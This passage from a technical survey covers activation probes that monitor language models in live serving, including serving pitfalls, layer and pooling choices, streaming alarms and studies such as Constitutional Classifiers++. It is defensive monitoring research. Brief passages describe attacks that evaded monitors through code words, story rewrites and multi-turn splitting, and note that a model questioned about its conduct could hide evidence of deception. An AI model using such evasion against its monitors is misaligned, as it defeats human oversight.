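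Results from a system that transfers more data make the low overhead more believable. DMI-Lib sends every layer's activations to the CPU in the background, and Yu and colleagues found that this raised the time per output token on Llama-3.1-8B from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds. Across their models, which had up to 14 billion parameters, the increase stayed below 10% at up to 16 requests per second. Sending one number per token should add less delay. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) also reports near-normal serving latency for larger probes, with up to 35 million parameters, including on two mixture-of-experts models. None of these measurements comes from a trillion-parameter model, where the GPUs also spend time exchanging data.

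An overhead of zero can also mean that the monitor isn't running. *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (2026) describes adding measuring counters to a server with CUDA graphs on. In one test, the counters were missing from the graph, so they added no overhead and never changed during the workload. When the counters ran at full rate, a naive version cut throughput by 52.8%. It is therefore worth checking that scores change from token to token before trusting any latency figure. *ProbeX* passes a stricter check, because the activations it extracted matched those from Hugging Face almost exactly.

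The score for a token also arrives one decode pass after the token itself. Each pass takes the newest token as input and produces the next one, so when the model produces token 50, it has computed activations only up to token 49. An operator who wants to block a token before the user sees it has to hold the output back by at least one token.

### Cached prompts

Servers save time by keeping the attention results for text they have already processed. If a new request opens with the same text, the server skips that part of prefill, so the skipped tokens produce no new activations. This is common because many requests to the same application start with the same long instructions.

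*ProbeX* found that when a prompt was cached, the server recomputed only its last token. This didn't affect a probe that reads the last token, but one that reads tokens throughout the prompt lost 94.4% of its coverage on a workload where prompts began with the same text. Forcing the server to recompute everything restored the coverage but cut throughput by a factor of about 2.2, which few operators would accept. *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3*, by the model-hosting company Baseten, calls the cache hit rate the most consequential factor in the throughput of each copy of the model.

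A fix that takes less compute might be to cache the scores too. A simple linear probe's scores stay valid whenever the cached text does. vLLM's extraction feature already caches whole activations, and a score takes far less space. Sending the same long prompt twice and counting how many tokens receive a score each time would test for the blind spot.

### Mismatches between collection and serving

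A good probe can fail if the live server produces different activations for the same text than the setup used to collect its training data. To catch this, a builder can save the token IDs, activations and scores for perhaps a hundred conversations at collection time, then send the same conversations through the live server and compare the results.

The first step is to compare the two lists of token IDs, which should be identical. This comparison reveals differences in the chat template, the fixed text that marks whose turn it is and sometimes adds default instructions. Baseten reports that most quality problems in serving come from the part of the server that applies the template and handles inputs and outputs, not from compressed weights, which are usually blamed. One extra token near the start can alter every activation after it. Template differences matter most for a probe that reads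 the last token of the prompt, since that token usually belongs to the template.

The next check is that each vector belongs to the right token. Vectors can be misaligned if the code splits batches incorrectly, adds up chunk positions incorrectly, or pairs a decode score with the token the model has just produced instead of the one it took as input. Goodfire warns that some of SGLang's internal fields change meaning between prefill and decode, so code that works in one phase can fail in the other. Servers may also compute activations for tokens that never appear in the answer, either because the server runs past the end of the answer or because a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the main model rejects some of them.

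Comparing each live vector with the saved vectors for the same token and its neighbours can reveal such errors. The closest match should be the saved vector for the same token. The test should include a long prompt on a busy server, because a short prompt sent alone never runs the code that handles chunks and merged batches.

The vector can also come from the wrong place in the model. vLLM and SGLang pass two vectors from layer to layer, the latest update (u) and the running total without it (h), and *ProbeX* has to add them to recover the residual stream. A hook that saves only the first vector gets u when the probe needs h + u. Layer numbering also differs, so the output of layer 16 in these servers is entry 17 in the list that Hugging Face returns. According to vLLM's documentation page *Hidden State Extraction*, the vectors saved at the last layer have not gone through the model's final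 rescaling step, which other software may apply.

These errors show up when the builder compares the live vectors with Hugging Face's for the chosen layer and the layers on either side. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. *ProbeX* reached 0.9999. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the builder should also compare lengths.

A check is not enough for some new architectures, such as Kimi K3, where a builder would first have to decide which vector to treat as the residual stream. Kimi K3 carries a bank of earlier attention outputs through the whole stack, and LMSYS (2026) reports that this broke SGLang's standard assumptions about how layers connect.

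Small numerical differences remain even when everything else matches. The usual 16-bit format keeps only two or three significant digits, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. Reading an activation can also change the result, because it may force the server to round a number it would otherwise keep at higher precision. Yu and colleagues found that reading activations at most of their collection points left a small model's output identical to the last bit, but reading the attention queries and keys in 16-bit precision changed it.

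These differences usually do little harm, but they can matter even when the cosine similarity is high. At a similarity of 0.9999, two vectors of equal length still differ by about 1.4% of that length. A difference in a random direction hardly affects a weighted sum over 8,192 entries, but one along the probe's direction w could push a borderline case over the threshold. The most useful test is therefore to compare the final scores and count how many conversations switch between alarm and no alarm. The builder should repeat this test whenever the operator compresses the model's weights, because compression can change the activations by much more than rounding does.

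## Choosing the layer and the form of the probe

The builder has to decide which layer the probe should read and how it should turn the activations of a whole text into one score. The two choices affect each other, but trying every combination takes a lot of work, so builders usually make one choice and then the other. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes ranking the layers using a logistic regression on averaged activations, then comparing other designs on only the five best layers.

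### Finding the layer

The builder cannot tell from a model's architecture which layer suits a given target, so they train the same simple probe at many depths and compare the results, usually by cross-validation. They split the training data into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, repeat this until each part has been used for testing, and average the five scores. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B this way, and kept it even though layer 30 scored slightly higher in a later run.

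*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a mass-mean probe, whose direction w is the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. This probe needs no training loop, so sweeping all 32 layers of a model is quick. The paper's cross-validation also takes minimal pairs into account, because a probe trained on one half of a pair and scored on the other has already seen most of the text. Storage is manageable if the builder saves only the average activation of each text at each layer, which takes about 33 gigabytes for 25,000 answers across 80 layers of width 8,192.

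The builder should choose the layer before using the final test set. Suppose the probes on all 80 layers have a true AUROC of 0.90, and the test set measures each one with a standard error of about 0.01. If the errors were independent, the highest-scoring probe would score about 0.924 on average. Probes on neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes, so the real inflation is smaller, but the score is still biased upward.

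In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B to detect harmful prompts. Layer 12 of 32 did best on validation data. On the test set, layer 12 had an F1 score of 84.8%, while layer 10 had 85.2%. The right figure to report is 84.8%, because choosing layer 10 would have required looking at the test set.

### Why middle layers often do best

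Early layers mostly represent individual words and their neighbours. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that these layers lack abstract meaning, while the last layers are shaped by predicting the next word. A concept such as "this request is dangerous" should therefore be easiest to extract from the layers in between. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that the best layer was on average about 60% of the way through Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, on a multilingual benchmark unrelated to safety. Using the best representation instead of the final layer's output improved performance by up to 4 percentage points.

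The best depth varies with the target and the model. McKenzie and colleagues probed a layer 39% of the way through Llama-3.3-70B, whereas Obeso and colleagues probed for invented names at about 95%. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) found that about 75% worked best on GPT-4o, a closed model. A builder who can test only a few depths might try 25%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 75% and 95%.

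If a very early layer scores best on the validation data, that data may be too easy. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the standard validation procedure selected layers 4 and 5 of Llama-3.3-70B for two deception probes, probably because differences in wording were enough to separate the validation examples. At layer 4, the first probe's AUROCs on the test sets were only 0.47 to 0.65. For its main results, the study used layers 22 and 36, selected with role-play examples.

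Reading several layers helps when they hold different parts of the evidence. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a model needs an external tool to answer a question. On Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC was 0.912 for a probe on the middle layer, 0.908 for one on the last layer, and 0.936 for one that read every layer at once. Across six models, reading every layer beat the better of the two single layers by 0.024 to 0.033 AUROC. Testing each layer separately might have found a better single layer and narrowed the gap.

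On the 70B model, the all-layer probe reads the outputs of all 80 layers and the vectors that enter the first layer. It therefore needs about 664,000 weights, 81 times as many as a single-layer probe, and its saved activations take up 81 times the space. Kramár and colleagues save activations to disk because they read only one layer. Anthropic's team regenerates activations during training, and Kramár and colleagues suggest that this is because its Constitutional Classifiers++ probe reads every layer and saving the activations would take much more storage.

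Where the probe reads within a layer seems to matter less. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared the residual stream with the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps, and the average AUROCs were all between 0.951 and 0.956.

### From many tokens to one score

A text of n tokens produces n activations at the chosen layer, h₁ to hₙ. Pooling combines them. For each of the main designs, the table gives the score before the sigmoid and the probe's number of weights (including the bias b) for a model of width 8,192.

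| Form | Score | Weights | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | w·hₙ + b | 8,193 | Misses anything the last activation does not carry |
| Mean | average of w·hₜ, plus b | 8,193 | Dilutes short passages |
| Maximum | largest w·hₜ, plus b | 8,193 | Raises more false alarms as texts get longer |
| Attention | sum of aₜ(v·hₜ), plus b | 16,385 | Needs enough examples to learn which tokens matter |
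| Polynomial, degree 5 | mean-pooled linear score plus products of entries | 2,105,601 | Can overfit small datasets, and dilutes like the mean |

In the attention form, the weight on each token is

aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / sum over all tokens j of exp(q·hⱼ).

The probe learns a vector q, which determines each token's weight, and a vector v, which determines what the token contributes. The weights add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average of the tokens' contributions.

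For example, a linear probe might give the tokens in the invented message "Hi build malware thanks bye" scores of −3, 1, 4, −3 and −3. In an attention probe, v and b could give the same scores, while q·h is 3 for "malware" and 0 for the other four tokens. Since exp(3) is about 20, "malware" would then receive 20/24, or 83%, of the weight.

| Pooling | Score | After the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −3 | 0.05 |
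| Mean | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| Attention | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| Maximum | 4 | 0.98 |

At a threshold of 0.5, mean pooling misses the request and maximum pooling catches it. Adding 995 harmless tokens, each with a score of −3 and q·h = 0, leaves the maximum at 4 but lowers the mean to −2.99. The attention score falls to −2.86 because "malware" now receives only 2% of the weight.

The example makes the last token look less useful than it is. In a real model, attention carries information forward, so the activation at "bye" may reflect the request for malware. The example also makes the maximum score look more reliable than it is, because false alarms become more likely in longer texts. If one harmless token in 10,000 scores above the threshold by chance, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens has about a 10% chance of a false alarm, and one of 100,000 tokens is almost certain to cause one.

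On short texts, using the last token can work better than taking the mean or maximum over tokens. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* reports average AUROCs of 0.952 for the last token, 0.932 for the mean over the response, 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. No text was longer than 512 tokens, so the comparison does not cover long documents, where a harmful passage is easiest to miss.

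Results also depend on whether the probe was trained for the pooling method it uses. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), maximum pooling did worse than using the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC. But the direction was fitted at the last token and applied to every token, so the result doesn't show how a direction trained on all tokens would have done.

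Attention pooling has a mixed record. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) found it the strongest of four designs for a safety probe on the small model Llama-3.2-1B. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to reproduce Llama Guard's labels and found attention pooling consistently worse than a linear probe with mean pooling. They suggest that the probe learns little about which tokens to attend to when unsafe examples are rare, though balancing the classes better did not fully close the gap. Their finding may not fully apply to probes that read raw activations, because theirs read distances to reference examples instead.

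Attention pooling adds little work during decoding. Kramár and colleagues show that the operator need only keep two running totals for each q, the sum of exp(q·hₜ)(v·hₜ) and the sum of exp(q·hₜ), and divide the first by the second. Each new token updates these totals without another pass over earlier tokens.

### Polynomial probes

A linear probe gives each entry of the activation its own weight, so it cannot represent a rule such as "these two entries indicate harm only when both are large". A polynomial probe can, because it also multiplies entries together, in pairs for the degree-2 term, in triples for the degree-3 term, and so on. Gemma 3 27B's activations have 5,376 entries, so giving every pair its own weight would take 29 million weights, and giving every triple its own would take over 150 billion.

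Oldfield and colleagues avoid this by building each term from 64 learned directions. With z as the average activation of the prompt, the score is

s = b + w·z + sum over k = 2 to 5, and r = 1 to 64, of λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ.

Each u is a vector of the same length as z, and each λ is a single number. Raising u·z to the power k produces the products of z's entries without storing a separate weight for each product. On Gemma 3 27B the total is 1,381,889 weights, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe.

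The terms are trained in order, each frozen before the next is added, so the probe still works if the operator stops after any term. Stopping after w·z gives ordinary logistic regression. In live use, the probe computes the linear part first and continues only if the result is uncertain. With a cut-off of 0.2, for example, it would stop for prompts scoring below 0.2 or above 0.8, but would compute the degree-2 term for a prompt scoring 0.6. On Gemma, this method often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more weights per prompt than the linear probe.

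Oldfield and colleagues trained and tested the probes on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them adversarial. They also trained a small neural network with one hidden layer and about as many weights as the polynomial. The test F1 scores, averaged over five random seeds, were:

| Monitored model | Linear | Neural network | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0% | 88.5% | 88.9% |
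| Qwen3 30B | 85.5% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7% | 87.9% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2% | 83.8% | 84.5% |

The improvements over the linear probe range from almost nothing to 1.4 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 1,700 test prompts. All the probes scored between 95% and 98% on validation data, so scores fell far more between validation and test data than they differed between probe designs.

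The gain was larger on ToxicChat, a dataset with a different definition of harm. There the polynomial raised F1 from 46% to 58% on Gemma and reduced the false positive rate from 12.5% to 8.0%. Recall also rose, so a stricter threshold alone cannot explain the improvement.

Early stopping saves little computation, because running the full polynomial at every token would add only about one part in 20,000 to the computation of a 27-billion-parameter model. The extra weights are a greater burden in training, where they require more data and tuning, than in live use.

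### Long prompts in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues' January 2026 study is the most detailed comparison of pooling designs on long texts. It uses a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts, not answers. Such requests are hard to distinguish from legitimate security questions, such as how a past breach happened.

The training set contained about 3,200 prompts, none of them long. For testing, the team made long harmless prompts by surrounding ordinary coding requests with whole code repositories. These prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. The team built long attacks in a similar way, placing the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Training on such long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations did not fit in the accelerators' memory.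 The team therefore looked for probe designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

All the newer designs first pass each activation through a small neural network, which turns hₜ into a shorter vector yₜ. The MultiMax probe then uses several value vectors, or heads, and adds up the highest score that each one finds:

s = sum over heads of the largest v·yₜ.

Extra harmless text cannot lower this score, but it can raise it by chance. To reduce that risk, the rolling-mean probe computes an attention-weighted average over every window of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. This makes a single token with an unusually high score less likely to trigger an alarm, while a short harmful passage can still fill a window.

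The team also ran an automated search with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. The search started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. Both designs the team kept resembled MultiMax, which the search had found independently. The final version also uses the lowest value at each head and adds learned gates that scale the values.

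The results below use one threshold per classifier, chosen on validation data. The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean pooling | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
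| Rolling means with attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Mean and attention pooling fail as they do in the five-token example. MultiMax, like the maximum, is prone to false alarms, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The rolling-mean design largely solves the length problem, but it doesn't solve the problems caused by other changes in the traffic. It missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories to evade detection.

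A probe with a hidden layer starts training from random weights, so different random seeds produce different probes. The team trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. Compared with the median seed, this lowered the weighted error by 0.8 percentage points on average, but by only 0.3 for the typical design. For one design, the chosen seed did slightly worse than the median on the test. The choice of design mattered more than the choice of seed, since the median error was 6.4% for the linear probe and around 3% for the better designs.

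To compare designs, the team resampled the seeds many times and repeated the selection each time. The rolling-mean probe beat both linear baselines in every resample and the plain attention probe in more than 99.6% of them. It beat the AlphaEvolve probe in 51%, which is no reason to prefer either. These percentages account only for variation between seeds, not for the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts, which was considerable for some categories. The false positive rates on harmless multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests there were only 61 such conversations.

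The comparison probably overstates the automated search's performance slightly. The search had access to its scores on some long prompts, which were not used to tune the other designs. The team also believes that some of the early progress came from lucky seeds. On the search's own metric, it closed about half the gap between the attention probe and a perfect probe, but in the final comparison the error fell by just over a quarter, from 3.53% to 2.53%.

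One test of probe designs used Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model, and public datasets on subjects such as ethics, news and truthfulness. The test texts resembled the training texts. Plain attention pooling did as well as any other design, with a median AUROC about 0.03 above that of logistic regression from an earlier study, and MultiMax pooling did slightly worse than attention pooling. Designs built for long prompts are therefore of little benefit in a monitor that will only process short ones.

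The same check shows that a weak baseline can make a complicated probe look good. The team's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while the logistic regression reached about 0.95 on the same data. They attribute the gap to training settings tuned for much larger probes. If the linear probes in the Gemini comparison used similar settings, poor training may also explain some of their error. Even with better training, though, averaging over 900,000 tokens would still have diluted a short request.

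### Sparse autoencoder features as inputs

A single entry of an activation rarely means anything by itself, because models spread each concept over many entries and reuse each entry for many concepts. Instead of the raw activation, a probe can read the features of a sparse autoencoder, which are more numerous, easier to interpret and nearly all zero for any given token. Researchers disagree about whether this helps.

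*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested probes trained on sparse autoencoder features across a wide range of classification tasks. Its method runs the last token's activation through the autoencoder, selects the features whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples, and trains a probe on them. It found little or no benefit over the best methods using raw activations. A 2025 progress report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion and also found that these probes did worse on data unlike the training set.

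Tillman and Mossing had better results on GPT-4o. They trained an autoencoder with about 512,000 features, took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, and kept the 1,000 most informative features. With enough training data, this beat a raw last-token probe at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions. The pooling seems to explain much of the gain, but taking the maximum of each entry of the raw activations made probes worse, which makes sense because a high value in one entry has no fixed meaning. On film reviews, when labels were scarce, pooling the features did worse than reading the last token, which already summarised the sentiment.

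Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports a clearer success for feature probes. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agent. Goodfire ran Llama 3.1 8B alongside the main model and trained probes to label each token. For privacy reasons, it had to use synthetic training data. On real messages, feature probes had higher recall than raw-activation and attention probes, and Rakuten deployed them. DeBERTa, a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task, matched the feature probes when a detection had to cover the exact words and beat them when covering half of the words was enough.

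The studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement:

- Goodfire's labels apply to single tokens, while the studies with negative results classified whole prompts.
- Much of Rakuten's text is in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support. On English-only data, the feature probes lost their advantage.
- Goodfire's autoencoder had 8 features for every entry of the activation, while most earlier ones had 32. Goodfire suspects that larger ones split concepts too finely for probes trained on small datasets.
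- Tillman and Mossing compared their feature probes mainly with a last-token probe. The earlier studies used the best alternative they could find, which is a harder test.

It remains unsettled whether feature probes generalise better than other probes. Goodfire's feature probes generalised better than the others from synthetic to real messages. But when Tillman and Mossing trained feature probes on English and tested them on other languages, they generalised poorly compared with raw last-token probes.

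Feature probes also require a trained autoencoder, and Tillman and Mossing trained theirs on 136 billion tokens before fine-tuning. For a new open-weight model, feature probes are therefore worth trying mainly if a suitable autoencoder already exists, or if the live data will differ a lot from the training data and raw probes have failed on it.

### Asking the model first

Prompted probing adds a question about the property being detected before reading the activations. Tillman and Mossing put the text to be checked in a new prompt, followed by a yes-or-no question, such as whether the passage contains violence. The probe reads the activations at the last token of this prompt, just before the model would answer. The question leads the model to gather the relevant evidence at that token, so the probe has less to learn from examples.

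They found that this method was the most efficient when labels were scarce. When the language changed, or the inputs changed from single messages to conversations, it did as well as or better than an ordinary last-token probe in all four comparisons. Combining it with feature probes gave little further improvement, so feature probes were largely unnecessary.

An alternative to a probe is the model's own yes-or-no answer. This was a strong baseline that needed no labels, but probes did better with enough training data, especially at recognising wrong answers to factual questions. Adding the yes-or-no answer to a prompted probe as an extra input brought no substantial gain.

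Prompted probing loses the main advantage of an ordinary probe, because the model has to process the text again. Putting the question after the text reduces the computation when there are several targets, since the model can process the text once and then only a short question for each. During generation, an operator would have to repeat the check periodically, so prompted probing is better suited to reviewing finished answers or doubtful cases.

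Tillman and Mossing point out a further risk when the target is deception by the monitored model. A question about its conduct could prompt the model to hide the evidence, whereas an ordinary probe adds nothing to the text and so cannot have this effect. They saw no sign of the model hiding evidence, but their tasks gave it no strong incentive to deceive.

### When to use a larger probe

A good starting point is to train a logistic regression at each of six to ten layers, once on the last token's activations and once on the mean across all tokens. The builder should tune the regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small, because a poorly tuned baseline would make alternatives look better than they are. This first round takes little time once the activations are saved to disk.

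The builder can use the errors on validation data to decide what to change. If the probe misses short passages in long texts, the builder should try maximum or rolling-mean pooling first, since neither adds weights to a linear probe. If the probe fails even on short texts whose labels are correct, it may help to use attention pooling, a polynomial probe or activations from several layers.

The builder should then test whether the larger probe improves on the logistic regression. The builder can train the larger probe with ten or more seeds. The logistic regression's solution doesn't depend on the seed, so the builder can retrain it on ten random resamples of the training data instead. The builder should evaluate both probes on the same validation sets, including one that differs from the training data in the way live traffic is expected to, and compare their recall at a false positive rate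 the operator can tolerate. The larger probe is justified if its median run beats the logistic regression's by clearly more than the variation between runs of either probe, and if the advantage holds on the validation set that differs from the training data. The Gemini team's rolling-mean probe would meet this standard on long prompts. The polynomial probe's gain of 0.04 points on Qwen3 30B would not, and many larger probes will also fall short when there are few labels.

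## Turning token scores into an alarm while the model writes

A probe that runs during decoding has to score unfinished text. After token 50, it can use only the activations of tokens 1 to 50 and anything the program has stored about them. An answer about chemistry can stay harmless for 300 tokens and then give a dangerous instruction. Ideally, the monitor raises an alarm soon after that instruction begins, but not before it.

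Many of the pooling methods from the previous section work under this constraint, since the program can update a mean, a maximum or an attention-weighted average as each token arrives. During generation, the program compares the score with the threshold after every token, instead of once for the finished text, and a single crossing raises an alarm.

### Smoothing the scores

Scores for single tokens jump around, so operators usually smooth them before applying the threshold. The common method is an exponential moving average:

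s_t = a·z_t + (1 − a)·s_(t−1)

Here z_t is the probe's score for token t before the sigmoid, s_t is the smoothed score, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the average reacts.

Suppose a, the weight on the newest token's score, is 0.2, the smoothed score starts at 0, and the alarm fires above 2. If one token scores 5 and its neighbours score 0, the smoothed score peaks at 0.2 × 5 = 1, then falls to 0.8 and 0.64, so the alarm doesn't fire. If every token scores 5, the smoothed score rises to 1, 1.8 and then 2.44, and the alarm fires on the third token. With the same scores, the alarm would fire on the fifth token if a were 0.1, and on the second if a were 0.3.

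The alarm usually takes longer to fire than it does when the average starts from 0, because harmless text tends to score well below 0. If the earlier tokens all scored −3, the average is at −3 when the run of 5s begins, and the alarm takes five tokens to fire. Even with smoothing, one extreme token can set off the alarm if it scores above 10 when the average is at 0, so an operator might also want to cap the scores.

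A simple average of the last 16 scores would have much the same effect, but the server would have to store 16 numbers for each conversation instead of the one needed for the moving average.

### Why long answers raise more false alarms

If each harmless token has a probability q of raising an alarm, and the tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in T tokens is

1 − (1 − q)^T.

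If the false-alarm rate per token, q, is 0.01%, a 10,000-token answer has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a q of about one in a million.

In practice, the scores of nearby tokens are correlated. A passage about virus culture may raise the scores of 20 tokens in a row, and smoothing adds to the clustering because neighbouring averages share most of their inputs. Suppose the probe still flags 0.01% of tokens, but always in runs of 20. A 10,000-token answer then contains an average of one flagged token, or 0.05 runs. The chance of any false alarm is about 5%, compared with 63% if the flags were independent.

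Clustering therefore spares most answers, but the remaining false alarms fall on the same subjects. A virologist might trigger the monitor every day while most users never do. The per-token rate can also change within an answer. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) found in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* that their probes flagged a larger share of tokens as a healthy response went on.

For these reasons, setting the threshold on whole answers is safer. The builder runs the complete monitor, smoothing included, on 1,000 harmless validation answers and records the highest score each one reaches. To allow alarms on 5% of harmless answers, the builder sets the threshold so that 50 of the 1,000 reach it. The validation answers should be as long as those the monitor will score in use. De Negri and colleagues chose their thresholds by the same rule. On new prompts from the same sources, the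 false alarm rate was 4.5% to 5.6%, close to the intended 5%. On two sources they had kept out of training and validation, it fell below 1%, so a threshold set this way can be much stricter than planned.

### Anthropic's probe for Claude

Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic published in January 2026, shows how the company solved these problems for a closed model. The monitor checks whether the model is helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier system read the answers without the prompts, and attackers beat it by getting the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. A probe on the answer's activations is less vulnerable to this trick because attention carries information from the prompt into those activations.

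For each token, Cunningham and colleagues join the activations from all layers into one vector and take a weighted sum of its entries. They estimate this would take about 377,000 operations per token on the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 8 billion for running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a text monitor. Their calculation uses a width of 4,096 instead of the actual 5,376, but the gap is so large that correcting this hardly changes the comparison.

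Training is harder than scoring because each label covers a whole exchange. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training labels that paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe's score there towards 50%. That would make the probe useless during generation.

The team made two changes to the training. The first averages the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot decide the result. The second gives each position t a weight in the loss that depends on its window average, m_t:

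weight of t = exp(m_t) / sum over all positions j of exp(m_j)

Positions where the probe already suspects harm therefore dominate the loss. Suppose an exchange has only four positions, with window averages of −4, −3, 1 and 4. The last one gets 95% of the weight and the first two get about 0.1% between them. The loss, which is higher the more the scores disagree with the label, comes out as follows:

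| True label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the weights above |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.85 | 0.04 |
| Harmless | 1.35 | 3.89 |

In a harmful exchange, the low scores at the start now add almost nothing to the loss, so the probe can score a harmless opening as harmless. The one confident mistake in a harmless exchange adds nearly three times as much as before. This suits live use, where one false alarm can cut off an entire answer.

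In use, the team replaces the sliding window with an exponential moving average, which they did not try in training.

The probe was trained on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons information. The training data included no exchanges from these people. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. More attacks succeeded when the probe read fewer layers or when either of the two training changes was removed. The probe did better than a small text classifier and almost as well as one about three times that size, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

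Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the 1.4% attack success rate may be too low. They judged the harm in the complete answer, but counted an attack as stopped if the probe fired at any point while the model was writing, even on the last token, after the user had read everything else.

In the December 2025 trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger text classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05% for refusal. The combined system added only 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's previous system had. Paid attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to discover. These results are for the combined system, and the team tested the probe by itself only on stored attacks.

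### False alarms from technical vocabulary

Because the weighted loss concentrates on the highest-scoring positions, a probe can do well in training by learning to recognise a few alarming words. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, argue that this is why such probes still flag biologists who use their field's vocabulary. The training data for Anthropic's probe already included many harmless technical conversations, so the researchers blame the training objective as well as the data. Two of them, Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei, also worked on the earlier system.

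Their method keeps the 16-token windows but, in training, scores an exchange by the average of its eight highest-scoring windows, to make the probe find evidence in several places. I doubt this is enough on its own, because neighbouring windows overlap. One extreme token raises the scores of 16 consecutive windows, so all eight of the highest could contain it.

A second change, which should help with that, adds a penalty for uneven scores to the loss on harmless exchanges. The penalty is a weighted variance of the window averages, multiplied by 0.01. Each window's weight is the sigmoid of half its score, so suspicious windows count most. Three windows at −2 give a penalty of 0, whereas two at −2 and one at 3 give 0.06. The researchers do not apply the penalty to harmful exchanges, where the evidence may be spread over separate passages. When they tried it there, detection got worse.

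He and colleagues tested the method mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. On biological weapons data, it raised recall at a 1% false positive rate by about 36% over strong earlier probes. This appears to be a relative gain, not 36 percentage points. The baseline AUROC was already 0.974, and the method removed 31% of the remaining error, which would bring AUROC to about 0.982.

The gains depend on the kind of text. On chemical weapons data, the method beat Anthropic's training objective by 1.6 to 7.9 points on a version of AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates. On a broader set of high-stakes conversations, the advantage was only 0.3 to 1.1 points, and the best older probe sometimes beat the method by up to 1.4 points. Those conversations averaged about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the weapons data, so evidence had less text in which to build up. The researchers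 suspect that the looser definition of "high-stakes" also reduced the advantage.

They found that the outputs of the attention or feed-forward steps consistently worked better than the residual stream. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* had found almost no difference, so a builder whose tools can extract all three should probably compare them on their own target.

### Detecting a failure and warning of one

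A correct alarm can still come too late. De Negri and colleagues distinguish detection, which raises the alarm after a failure has started, from early warning, which raises it before. To tell them apart, someone has to mark the onset, the first token of the failure.

They studied repetition loops, in which a model repeats the same text until it reaches its length limit. They placed the onset at the first token of the first pass through the loop, before a reader could know that the text would repeat. If they had placed it later, every alarm would have looked earlier. Claude Sonnet 5 marked the onsets, and human reviewers checked every test-set response that had hit the limit.

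The experiment used Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with ten responses from each model to each of 3,630 prompts. The probes were linear and read one layer. Their training labels turned positive 256 tokens before a loop's onset, so that they would learn to fire early. The threshold allowed alarms on 5% of healthy responses. The table gives the results for probes on the unmodified models, and its last three columns cover only the loops on which an alarm fired.

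| Model | Loops that raised an alarm | Median first alarm | First alarm before onset | Same, on new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 100% | 172 tokens before onset | 66% | 46% |
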